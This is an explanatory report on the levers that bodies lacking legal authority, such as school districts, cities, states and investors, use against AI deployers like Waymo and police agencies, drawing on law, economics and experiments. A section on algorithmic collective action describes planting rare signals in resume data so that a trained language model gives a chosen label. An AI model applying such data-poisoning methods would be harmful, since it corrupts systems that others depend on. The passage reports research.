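# How Bodies Without Legal Authority Try to Change AI Deployment

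## Bodies without authority over AI deployers, and what they can do

On November 20, 2025, the Austin Independent School District in Texas complained to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses nineteen times since the school year began. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

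The district could not make Waymo comply because it lacked jurisdiction, the legal power to order a deployer to act or stop and to punish it if it does not. A deployer is the organization that decides to use an AI system on people or in public, such as a police force, a federal agency or a robotaxi company. The supplier, which sells or hosts the system, is often a separate firm, though Waymo is both deployer and supplier. Many other bodies also lack jurisdiction. A city may object to what federal agents do with its cameras, or an investor may object to the customers of a company whose shares it holds, but neither can order a change. They do have levers, which are means by which a body without jurisdiction tries to change a deployer's decision.

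### How a body comes to lack jurisdiction

A body may lack authority over an AI deployer for one of three reasons: a higher law bars local rules, the deployer answers to a higher government, or the deployer is located elsewhere.

Austin cannot regulate self-driving cars because Texas lawmakers barred cities from doing so in 2017, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The current statute, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, prohibits every political subdivision from setting its own rules for how self-driving vehicles run. That power belongs to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), which grants companies permission to operate and can restrict or revoke it, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies did not need that permission until the end of May 2026, so when the district wrote its letter, even the department had no permit to revoke.

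The district's one remaining authority was enforcing traffic law. Its police ticketed Waymo 25 times between August 2025 and early March 2026, and Waymo paid every ticket on time. But a ticket punishes a single offense and gives the district no say over where or when the cars run.

In the simplest case, a body lacks authority because the deployer is outside its territory. A city's ordinances stop at the city line, and the police of the next town answer to their own council. Other deployers answer to a higher government, and federal agencies are the main example. When New York passed laws in 2026 that would subject federal officers to state criminal penalties for how they do their jobs, the Justice Department sued. Its *Complaint of the United States* (2026) relies on an appeals court ruling from the same year that bars states "from controlling federal governmental functions in any manner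 and to any degree".

A city council does have authority when the deployer is its own police department. It can ban the department from using a technology, as San Francisco did with facial recognition in 2019. About three years later, the digital-rights group EFF counted at least sixteen more municipalities that had done the same. But the council has only influence over federal agents working in the city, neighboring police departments, and companies wherever state law preempts local rules. A ban that a city's own officers obey is therefore weak evidence that the city can change what other deployers do.

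### The two technologies at the center of most disputes

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a faceprint, a list of numbers designed to be similar for pictures of the same person. Police mostly use it for identification. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, such as a still from a surveillance camera, and the software compares its faceprint with a database of known faces, such as mug shots or driver's license photos, and returns the closest candidates. Because the software ranks candidates by resemblance, the top one can be the wrong person, and always is when the right person is not in the database. Verification checks one face against one stored faceprint, as a phone does when it unlocks. EFF also describes software that follows a face from camera to camera, and "face analysis", which vendors promote as a way to infer emotions or demographic traits. An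 identification search needs an image, a database and the software, and a different organization may control each.

A license plate reader is a camera, mounted on a pole or patrol car, that uses image recognition to read the plates of passing vehicles and logs each one with the time and place in a searchable database. Software can check every plate against a list of wanted vehicles and alert officers within seconds, and officers can search the log later to see where a car has been. The log covers everyone who drives past, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. Departments can share their logs, so an officer hundreds of miles away may be searching records from a small town's cameras. To identify a person from a plate, officers need the state's registration record, which is why motor vehicle departments often come up in disputes about surveillance.

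### The levers and who holds them

Moral suasion is an appeal to duty, values or reputation with no penalty attached, and anyone can try it. A public request is a published call for a named deployer or supplier to stop, pause or change a use of AI. In practice, either can come close to a threat. Austin's lawyers, for example, added that the district was considering all its legal remedies against Waymo.

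Procurement refusal means declining to buy from a supplier, or ending a contract, to change what that supplier or others do. Only customers can do this, and its effect presumably depends on how much their business matters to the supplier. For example, a city can threaten to stop buying plate readers, but a school district cannot put the same pressure on a robotaxi company if it buys no rides.

Data denial means cutting off data that a deployer or developer needs. State motor vehicle departments can do this, as can cities with camera logs, universities with research datasets and owners of websites that AI developers copy for training. Driver records show that a body can have this power without knowing it. About 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada query state records through Nlets, a nonprofit network, and each state chooses which agencies may see what. Senator Ron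 Wyden's office reports in *Wyden, Espaillat and 38 Members of Congress Urge Democratic Governors* that in the year before October 1, 2025, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made 292,114 queries for driver and vehicle data, and Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, made 605,116. Together these were about 0.3 percent of the more than 290 million queries that passed through the network. The forty lawmakers asked nineteen governors to block ICE's access. They said few states had done so because of an "information gap", with few state officials understanding how their own data was shared.

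The lawmakers could not command the governors either. They asked the governors to use their stronger powers, and a good deal of pressure is indirect in this way.

Investors' formal tool is the shareholder proposal, a resolution put to a company's annual meeting that is usually advisory even if it passes. They can also press managers in private or sell their shares. Police forces and federal agencies have no shareholders, so investors have to press the companies that supply them with AI.

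A self-binding pledge is a promise about one's own conduct. A university may pledge not to do certain research, or a supplier may pledge not to sell to police. Each has full authority over what it promises, but it is doubtful whether the pledge changes how anyone else behaves. Sanctuary policies, the state and local rules that limit help to federal immigration enforcement, are similar but have the force of law.

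### Why states may refuse to help federal agencies

States can usually withhold records from a federal agency lawfully because of a rule that American lawyers call anti-commandeering. The federal government may pass its own laws and enforce them with its own staff, but it may not order states to do that work for it. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, which do not include issuing orders to state governments, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people.

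The Supreme Court first used this reasoning to strike down a law in *New York v. United States* (1992), where Congress had told states either to take ownership of radioactive waste or to regulate it as instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress had required local police to run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court held that the federal government may not command state or local officers to "administer or enforce a federal regulatory program", however routine the task. In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. A lower court had upheld the ban because it did not order states to do anything, but the Supreme Court found no real difference between ordering a state to act and ordering it not to.

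Judges still apply the rule to sanctuary policies. On October 15, 2026, a federal judge upheld New York City's limits on sharing information with immigration agents. The judge described the government's argument as "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment" (Somin, 2026, *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*). *Court Says Local Police Can’t Be Forced to Spend Resources* (Grawert, 2026) reports a similar outcome for Boston.

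The rule's limits matter as much as the rule.

States may legally decline to help federal agencies, but the federal government argues that some refusals go further. New York's Green Light Law of 2019 generally keeps the state's driver records from federal immigration agencies. When the Justice Department sued over the law, it conceded that states have this right but maintained that it is "not a freedom to stand in the way". A district judge dismissed the case in December 2025, finding that the disputed provisions control what New York's own officials do with New York's data and "do not directly regulate the federal government", as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s ‘Green Light Law’ Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025) reported. The government appealed in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*.

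A state that relies on withholding data also has some reason to worry about Reno v. Condon (2000). In that case the Court upheld a federal law that restricts how states disclose driver records, reasoning that Congress was regulating states as owners of databases, alongside private companies that resell the same information. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), a legal commentary prepared for Congress, treats this as a settled exception for laws that regulate states and private actors evenhandedly. The law in Condon limited disclosure, and the decision did not settle whether Congress could use the same reasoning to compel it.

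Congress can offer states money in exchange for help it cannot order them to give, as long as the conditions leave them a real choice. The Supreme Court set that limit in 2012, when it stopped Congress from threatening states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program, and lawsuits over grants to sanctuary cities depend on the same limit. Congress can also regulate companies and individuals directly, and a valid law of that kind overrides conflicting state law. The anti-commandeering rule therefore protects a state that refuses to share its data, but it would not protect a state's rules for AI companies from a federal statute. It also doesn't protect a city from its own state, so Texas can give Austin the kind of order that Congress cannot give Texas.

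The last, practical limit is that a state's refusal does not stop federal agents from doing the work themselves. *Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* (Bulman-Pozen, 2026) identifies the federal government's sidelining of states altogether as a new challenge for them.

### Grading results

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question for most of these disputes. An outcome scale with five steps does better:

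1. No change: the deployer carries on as before.
2. A promise: the deployer or supplier announces that it will change something.
3. Changed settings or terms: the use continues in altered form, for example after a software update or under a new contract clause.
4. One use ended: a particular deployer stops a particular use.
5. All use ended: nobody in the place or sector at issue uses the system for that purpose any longer, by any route.

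The scale rates decisions, and a decision may not achieve what the body wanted. Waymo assured the Austin school district on November 5, 2025 that software updates had dealt with the school bus problem, but the district recorded five more violations in the next two weeks.

Anything that looks like step four also needs a check for displacement, meaning that the use continues through another supplier, agency, data source or place after someone acts to stop it. A city might cancel a contract, and its police might then sign with a competitor. A robotaxi company might leave one town and put the same cars in another. EFF describes a real case in San Francisco, where the police may not run facial recognition. They circulated a bulletin with a photo of an unknown suspect, another agency ran the search unasked, and the San Francisco police used the result. Some cities wrote their bans to prevent this.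 Berkeley, for example, forbids its staff to use information from facial recognition, whatever its source.

Displacement is often partial, and its extent matters. Newsday noted in its report on the Green Light ruling that immigration agents can still get the driver records New York withholds if they obtain a court order or judicial warrant. But an agent who must persuade a judge about one driver has much less access than one who can look up anyone at will. Displacement also takes effort to detect, so where nobody has checked the other routes, the accurate grade for an ended use is "one use ended, displacement unknown".

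### The problem of credit

A deployer that changes course after pressure may have done so for some other reason. In the Waymo dispute, the company updated its software in November 2025 after meeting the district's officials, and in December it issued a software recall over the school buses. The district's request may have prompted these changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator with power over vehicle defects, had already opened an investigation in October (Michigan Public, 2025), a month before the district's letter. Waymo cars had been failing to stop for school buses in Atlanta as well.

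The letter may still have mattered by a side route. Four days after the district sent it, the regulator's head of defect investigations, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, cited it to Waymo and asked whether the company had stopped its cars at the requested hours and whether it planned a recall. If the district got results, it may have got them by catching the attention of a body with jurisdiction. (The regulator is still at it: on November 9, 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).)

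Comparing deployers that came under pressure with those that didn't helps in such cases. If both made the same change at the same time, the pressure deserves little credit. Records from the time, such as internal e-mails or the minutes of the meeting where a council let a contract lapse, are also good evidence. Public statements are weaker because everyone involved has a reason to slant them. A company may prefer to call a concession a routine update, and campaigners like to report victories. Wyden's office, for example, listed five states that had blocked ICE's access to driver data, and said that one of them, Washington, had acted after talks with the people who wrote the letter. That may well be true, but the claim comes from those same people.

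Researchers who look only at replies to letters can also miss real changes. A deployer may refuse in public and quietly change its practice a year later. A supplier that never received a letter may shelve a product after watching a rival's troubles.

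## Theory and experiments on appeals, refusals and withheld inputs

A body without jurisdiction cannot fine a deployer or give it orders, so a deployer that gives way must have some other reason. Economists have theorized about such reasons since the 1970s, mostly with companies, customers and shareholders in mind. Experiments came later, and few involve the kind of organization that deploys AI on the public.

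### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organization does can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A city that drops its license plate reader supplier uses exit, and an investor who files a shareholder proposal uses voice. Hirschman worried that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway, which he had studied, served its customers badly despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and losing them did not push the railway's managers to improve because it could fall back on public money.

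A city that cancels a contract takes the same risk, because it gives up some of the bargaining power it had as a customer to press for different settings. A school district that buys no rides from Waymo has no business to withdraw.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare exit, which covers divestment and consumer boycotts, with voice, which means engagement by shareholders. In the model, companies harm outsiders and some people care about the harm. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice produces the best outcome for society. Exit does that only if everybody is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither generally produces the best outcome.

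Shareholders need little goodwill to use voice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to prevent $150 million of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the company would lose $10,000, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain about $50 million on net. If she cares about other people's money 1 percent as much as her own, that gain is worth about $500,000 to her, so she would vote yes if her vote could decide the matter. If she sells her shares instead, somebody who cares less buys them, and the company goes on much as before.

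The model depends on binding votes, while most real shareholder proposals are only advisory. It also offers little to people who own no shares, which may be why exit stays popular. *Exit vs. Voice*, a plain-language account of the same work by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, puts the share of Americans boycotting at least one company at 38 percent.

### Private politics

A campaign group or a school district usually has no stake in the company it wants to change. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, developed a theory about such outsiders in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001). Private politics is bargaining between activists and firms that does not go through government. Activists cannot command a firm, so their influence comes from the possibility that the public will take their side. The firm has to weigh the cost of a concession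 against what a successful campaign would cost it.

Baron distinguished three reasons a firm might make a concession. It may expect to profit, its managers may be altruistic, or an activist may have threatened it. An outsider can't tell which reason applies from the concession alone, as with Waymo's software updates.

He also pointed out that a concession changes a firm's position against its rivals. A police software supplier that withdraws under pressure may therefore lose its customers to a competitor that has received no letters. Campaigners can expect this, so they need a plan for the competitor too.

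### What divestment does to the cost of capital

Divestment has the most exact theory of any form of exit. An investor who sells shares in a surveillance company takes no money out of it, because another investor buys them. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, identify two ways the sale might still affect the company. The new owners might push it to behave better, but that is unlikely when the sellers were the ones who cared. Or the share price might have to fall to attract buyers, which would raise the company's cost of capital (the return it must offer investors) and leave it with fewer projects worth doing.

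Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set out the size of that second effect in slides under the same title. The gap that divestment opens between the cost of capital of targeted and other firms is approximately:

**Change ≈ M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

M is the market risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rather than safe assets, which they take as 6 percent a year. The other inputs describe the campaign:

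- V is the targeted firms' share of the market, 27 percent.
- γ is the share of investment money that refuses to hold those firms, 2 percent.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of targeted firms and the rest, 0.93.

The result is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company that had to offer investors 8 percent would now have to offer 8.0044 percent.

The correlation does much of the work. When two groups of stocks rise and fall together, an ordinary investor can hold more of one and less of the other at almost no extra risk, and so needs hardly any discount to do it. The term γ/(1 − γ) compares the money that refuses with the money left to absorb the shares. At 2 percent it is about 0.02, and at 80 percent it is 4. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. Their slides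 also try a much higher estimate of γ from the impact investing industry, 33 percent, and get 10.6 basis points. (In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, the figure on an industry estimate is 8.)

They tested the prediction on share prices from 2002 to 2021, looking at when companies entered or left the FTSE4Good index, a list of firms that meet social and environmental standards. Entering the index raised a share's price by 0.24 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

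The main objection is that other research does find a financial effect from shunning companies. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) notes evidence of a "sin" premium, or higher returns on stocks that many investors avoid. The best-known study, Hong and Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009), found it in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. If investors demand that premium because so many funds refuse to hold the stocks, the formula is missing something, perhaps because real investors don't rebalance as smoothly as the model's investors do. But investors also want higher returns for tobacco companies' unusual legal risks.

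The objection is weaker for AI than for tobacco. A campaign against suppliers of police software would target a tiny share of the market rather than 27 percent, and V multiplies everything else in the formula. Bad publicity from a divestment campaign could still hurt such a company, but publicity is not a term in the formula.

### A decision rule, for illustration

The theories so far all involve substitutes, such as other buyers for the shares or other suppliers for the police. A simple rule illustrates the role of substitutes, using only invented numbers.

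Withholding data from a deployer reduces the value of the use to what it would be with the best substitute. A public request succeeds only if the deployer would lose more by refusing than by complying. The loss from refusing is the damage to its reputation, plus the chance that a body with authority steps in multiplied by the penalty that body would impose.

Suppose a police department searches a neighboring city's plate reader log, and the city asks it to stop. The searches are worth $100,000 a year to the department. In one case, it could instead buy similar data from a company, worth $90,000 after the purchase price. In the other, its best alternative is to send officers out to look for cars, worth $15,000. Refusing the request would do $20,000 of damage to the department's reputation and carry a 10 percent chance that the state legislature imposes a $300,000 penalty.

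| Thousands of dollars | Good substitute | No good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the searches | 100 | 100 |
| Value with the best substitute | 90 | 15 |
| Cost of being cut off, or of agreeing to stop | 10 | 85 |
| Cost of refusing the request (20 + 10% × 300) | 50 | 50 |
| Response to the request | Agrees | Refuses |

The department agrees to stop when it would lose little by stopping, because it can do the same searches elsewhere. The city would get its announcement, but drivers would be about as exposed as before. Ready agreement is therefore a reason to check whether the searches have moved. If the department has no good substitute, it refuses the request, but here the city can shut off the log without the department's agreement, which costs the department $85,000.

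A school district has no log to withhold from a robotaxi company, so its best chance is to make it more likely that someone with power intervenes. In the example with no good substitute, the department would give way once the chance of intervention passed about 22 percent. The Austin district's letter may have worked by raising that chance.

Real deployers are not the single, careful decision-maker that the rule assumes, weighing every gain and loss. A federal agency may lose no reputation when a hostile city criticizes it, and its leaders may even welcome the criticism. A company may refuse a request it could easily grant because it fears fifty more. The official who makes the decision may never bear its consequences.

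### Moral appeals in Kyoto

The rule also doesn't account for a deployer that complies because its managers think the request is right, and moral suasion relies on such managers. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) tested how much an appeal changes behaviour, and for how long, among electricity customers in Kyoto prefecture, Japan.

The researchers wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in one area and enrolled 691 households, giving each a smart meter, a display and about $240 for taking part. They randomly assigned 153 to a control group, 154 to moral suasion and 384 to a price incentive. On the afternoon before a very hot or very cold weekday, the moral suasion group got a text message asking them to use less electricity during the next day's peak hours. The price group got a message that electricity in those hours would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour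 instead of about 25. There were 15 such days in summer 2012 and 21 the following winter.

Over the first three treatment days, households that received the appeal used 8 percent less peak electricity than the control group. Over the next three, the reduction was about 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and after that it was close to zero. The researchers then stopped the messages for about three months. When the messages started again in winter, the 8 percent reduction returned and faded just as quickly.

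Prices worked much better than the appeal, cutting peak use by about 15 percent in summer and 16 percent in winter. Higher prices produced larger cuts, and the effect held up fairly well over repeated days. The price group continued to use less after the experiment stopped charging them more, while the appeal had no lasting effect. Neither group shifted its use into other hours of the day, and the price group even used a little less in the hours around the peak.

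The moral suasion group had 154 households, so the estimates for each set of three days are rough, and the study could have missed a lasting reduction of a few percent. The households had also volunteered. Ito and colleagues found that the volunteers resembled a random sample of their neighbors in income and electricity use, but warned that they might be unusually willing to respond.

How far these results apply to a police department or a company depends on what the appeal asks for. The Kyoto households had to be persuaded again every hot afternoon, whereas an agency that changes a search setting or lets a contract lapse decides once, and inertia then favors the change. The fading seems more relevant to requests for daily restraint, such as asking officers not to use a tool for immigration cases while leaving them able to. But the households were giving up a bit of air conditioning for a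 goal that few people would dispute. Immigration agents asked to stop using driver records would be giving up something they consider central to their job, and many would reject the premise of the request.

The experiments on organizations that come closest to this problem involve letters backed by legal authority. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Uruguay that sent letters to more than 20,000 firms with the tax authority's backing. Firms paid more tax after reading about audits, but their response did not vary with the audit probabilities in the letters as it would if they were carefully calculating expected penalties. This counts against the part of the decision rule that multiplies the chance of a penalty by its size. A vivid threat may have more effect than its expected cost would justify.

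Worthy, John and Vannoni asked English parish councils for information, sometimes informally and sometimes under the freedom of information law (*Transparency at the Parish Pump*, 2017). The legal requests worked better. The experiment did not cover the case that matters most here, in which a body with no authority asks a deployer to give up something valuable.

### Simulated data strikes

Researchers can study data denial by simulating it and measuring its effect on the system. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) did this with movie recommendations. In a data strike, users refuse to supply the data that a company's system learns from. Strikers in the simulation deleted their ratings but kept using the service, while boycotters left altogether.

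The main dataset held a million ratings by 6,040 people. The researchers removed randomly chosen users, retrained the system, and measured the share of people's highly rated movies that it showed them, counting zero for anyone who had left. With everyone taking part, the share was 77.4 percent. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut it to 53.9 percent, while a data strike by the same 30 percent cut it only to 76.7 percent.

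That 0.7-point drop is half the benefit of personalization. A system that uses no personal data and ranks movies by average rating scores only 1.4 points below the full system. A strike by 37.5 percent of users lowered the system's performance to the level of a method from 1999.

Strikers got worse recommendations because the system no longer knew their tastes. Everyone else got slightly worse ones because the system had less data to learn from. The harm to non-strikers was much smaller in the larger dataset, which had many other people with similar tastes. A 30 percent strike removed 25.4 percent of the personalization benefit for non-strikers in the dataset of one million ratings and 4.2 percent in the dataset of 20 million.

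A state that withholds driver records is in the strikers' position with respect to its own drivers. Immigration agents cannot learn a New Yorker's address from Ohio's records, so they need another source on that person. A university that withholds photographs from a company training facial recognition is attempting the weaker kind of damage, because the company can learn about faces from other people's photographs. The state can therefore act alone, while the university needs either unusual data or many others to withhold their photographs too.

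Unusual data did help strikers in the simulations. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the remaining women lost about four times as much accuracy, in percentage terms, as the men did. For fans of horror films the ratio was about seven. A strike by a group whose tastes the rest of the data doesn't cover can do concentrated damage, but much of it falls on people with similar tastes.

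All of these strikes depend on past data being deleted and the company retraining without it. *Data Leverage* (2020) argues that the effect of strikes in general depends on rules that force companies to retrain or delete their models. Otherwise the company keeps the benefit of data it has already trained on.

### Language models and job matching

Later work on larger systems also finds that the effect of withholding inputs depends on whether substitutes are available. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. Honoring the opt-outs removed 8 percent of the training text. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 with those pages included and 42.8 with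 them removed, which is no real difference.

Then they removed every article from 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had refused, and the average was 42.6. Much of the news remained in the data because other sites republish articles and repeat their facts. Even in the opted-out version of the dataset, they found New York Times passages on other websites. Medicine was the exception, as a model given the withheld medical pages late in training did noticeably better on medical knowledge. Publishers with specialized content may therefore have more to bargain with. These models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and a larger model might benefit more or less from the missing text.

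The LinkedIn case looks like evidence the other way. In October 2024, LinkedIn stopped using Hong Kong members' data to train its generative AI after the city's privacy commissioner raised concerns. It resumed in November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore, where LinkedIn never stopped. After the cutoff, employees in Hong Kong left their jobs sooner, job openings stayed up longer, fewer postings led to hires, and wages fell. When LinkedIn resumed, matching between workers and jobs improved again.

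The reversal is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But the comparison is still mainly between two cities, and other changes in Hong Kong's economy during those months could have contributed to the result. Losing one city's data would also have to do a lot of harm to a model trained on members in many countries, which is hard to reconcile with the data strike results. If the effect is real, it largely harmed workers and employers, who had not made the decision. LinkedIn may have been little affected, and it got the data back.

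### Changing the data instead of withholding it

People who supply data can also change it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a group that makes up a fraction α of the people whose data a company trains on. The members agree to add a signal to their data, such as an odd character in a resume, and to pair it with an outcome they want, such as a label for a skill. The company's system learns to associate the signal with the outcome.

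Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained system gives the desired outcome to someone who carries the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a clean version of the result:

**S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α**

Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that contain the signal. If that share is one in a thousand, a group with 1 percent of the data is guaranteed at least 90 percent success, and a group with 0.2 percent is guaranteed about 50 percent. The rarer the signal, the smaller the group can be, because almost everything the system learns about the signal comes from the group's records. The smallest group that reaches a chosen level of success is called its critical mass.

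Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag the resumes with skills. Members inserted an unusual dash every twenty words. When members could also change the skill label, they consistently controlled the result with fewer than 125 resumes, under half a percent of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the resumes that already had the target label, and even then they could not reliably control the system's top choice.

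This tactic works on platforms that keep learning from what their users submit. It is little help to a city that objects to plate readers, because an officer who searches the log sees a plate and a time, and formatting can't change that. A motor vehicle department also couldn't plant false signals in its own records without betraying the drivers and courts that depend on them.

At the end of their paper, Hardt and colleagues give a short model of when people would join. They suppose that joining costs c and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit (a different γ from the one in the divestment formula). Joining is then worthwhile only once the group's success rate S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 40 percent of the time before a self-interested person would join. Until then, somebody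 has to pay or persuade the early members.

Work since then has mostly relaxed the assumption of a single group facing a simple learner. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* describes how Baumann and Mendler-Dünner extended this work to recommenders like those on streaming services. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) works out how much success a group can guarantee in advance from its members' pooled data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with differential privacy, which protects users by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model. That limit presumably also makes it harder for a small group to steer the system.

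Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that several groups may also act on the same system. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a group's guaranteed success falls as groups with other goals grow relative to it, and how much it falls depends on how common the signals are. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits for several groups when there is also noise, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates them for datasets of up to two million records.

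A group can also give its data to a competitor of the company it objects to. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht simulated this tactic. It deliberately strengthens the competitor, so it suits people who object to one company's conduct, but it would defeat a city's aim of ending the practice itself.

The companies in most of these studies train on whatever data they receive and take no countermeasures. A real company could filter out resumes full of strange dashes, or buy replacement data before a strike began. Vincent and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies, which have far richer data than outside researchers, could run the same simulations themselves and prepare for a strike in advance.

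## Statistical studies of sanctuary policies

Sanctuary policies are the best-measured case of local bodies withholding help from an agency they cannot command. Many counties adopted them on known dates, others never did, and the federal government kept records of arrests and deportations in both groups. The counties mostly withhold access to people in jail rather than AI, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. But unlike the simulations of data strikes, which had to assume how the other side would respond, these policies are real refusals that ICE has had more than ten years to respond to.

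### From a local arrest to a deportation

Local police do much of the work of finding people for ICE. *Reconsideration of Secure Communities rollout reveals preemptive local-federal cooperation in immigration enforcement* (Vargas Nunez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. When police arrest someone for any reason, they take fingerprints, which go to a state bureau and then to the FBI to be checked for outstanding warrants. Under the Secure Communities program, which began in 2008, the FBI also checks the fingerprints against Homeland Security databases. If the search flags a noncitizen who may be deportable, ICE can send the jail a detainer, a request to hold the person for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released so that agents can collect them.

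Localities decide whom to arrest and whether to honor a detainer, but they don't control the data sharing in between. Some jurisdictions tried to leave Secure Communities by ending the agreements they had signed. In August 2011, ICE terminated all the agreements and said that every jurisdiction would eventually have to take part. A county could presumably still keep fingerprints from ICE by not sending them to the FBI, but then its police would lose the warrant check. The attempt to withhold data therefore failed, and localities were left with refusing detainers.

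Sanctuary policies had strong leverage because ICE depended on jails. For most of the past decade, roughly 70 to 75 percent of its arrests inside the country were handovers from local jails and state or federal prisons, according to the *State Map on Immigration Enforcement* (2026) from ILRC, an immigrant-rights legal group. Third Way's *Sanctuary Isn't What You Think* points out that collecting someone from a cell also takes far fewer ICE resources than finding them at home or at work. Vargas Nunez and colleagues count about 1.23 million detainers and 740,000 transfers into ICE custody between 2009 and 2013.

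### Hausman's comparison of counties

David Hausman, then a researcher at Stanford, published the main study of what happens when jails refuse to hold people on detainers. Stanford Immigration Policy Lab (2020) summarizes its data and results. Hausman used data on 369,388 deportations between November 2008 and December 2015 that began with a local arrest. In 2014 and 2015, such deportations made up 55 percent of all deportations that ICE initiated inside the country. The analysis covered 296 large counties, which accounted for more than 80 percent of the deportations that began with a local arrest. Between 2010 and 2015, 140 of these counties adopted a policy against holding people on detainers or came under a state policy against it.

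Hausman compared the change in deportations in sanctuary counties with the change in other counties, because deportations were changing everywhere and a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deportations fell from 90 a month to 50 in counties that adopted a policy and from 90 to 75 in those that didn't. The best guess is that deportations in the sanctuary counties would also have fallen to 75 without the policies, so the estimated effect of the policies is the drop from 75 to 50, or one third. Counties also adopted their policies at different times, so no single national event is likely to explain the whole pattern.

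The real result was also a fall in deportations of about one third. The two groups of counties had looked roughly the same before the policies took effect, and they diverged within a few months afterward. Deportations of people with no criminal convictions fell by half. Hausman found no measurable effect on deportations of people with violent convictions. Many of the policies make an exception for people with such convictions, who often serve their sentences in state prisons, where ICE can easily find them.

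Hausman estimated that the policies prevented about 22,300 deportations between 2013 and 2015. Only about 3,300 of these, or 15 percent, were of people with no criminal convictions. Most of the rest must have been of people with nonviolent convictions, since the policies had no measurable effect on deportations of people with violent ones. The Immigration Policy Lab's statement that the policies "mostly spare the people with no convictions" is therefore misleading, although that group had the largest proportional drop in deportations.

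Hausman also tested the main objection to these policies, that they endanger the public. In 224 large counties that consistently reported crime data, the policies neither raised crime rates nor helped police solve crimes. *Sanctuary Cities and Crime* reports a reduction in crime. The policies may also help victims of domestic violence. *Police Trust and Domestic Violence* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Arenas-Arroyo 2019) studied the petitions that abused immigrants can file for legal status without their spouse's support. Tougher immigration enforcement cut the rate of petitions by 8.3 percent, and sanctuary policies raised it by 6 percent.

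Hausman had been a lawyer at the ACLU's Immigrants' Rights Project and still consulted for the ACLU, but the data came from ICE and the FBI, and the method is standard. The more serious doubts concern the comparison. If refusals in one county freed ICE officers to work harder in the next, deportations in the comparison counties would have risen, and the policies would look more effective than they were. The formal date of a policy can also be the wrong one to use. Vargas Nunez and colleagues found that transfers and deportations under Secure Communities began to rise when a state signed its agreement, on average more than a year before all its counties had joined. The rise occurred mostly where police already had a partnership with ICE. Sheriffs may also start refusing detainers before a policy requires it, or keep honoring them afterwards. The similar trends before adoption are somewhat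 reassuring about the timing.

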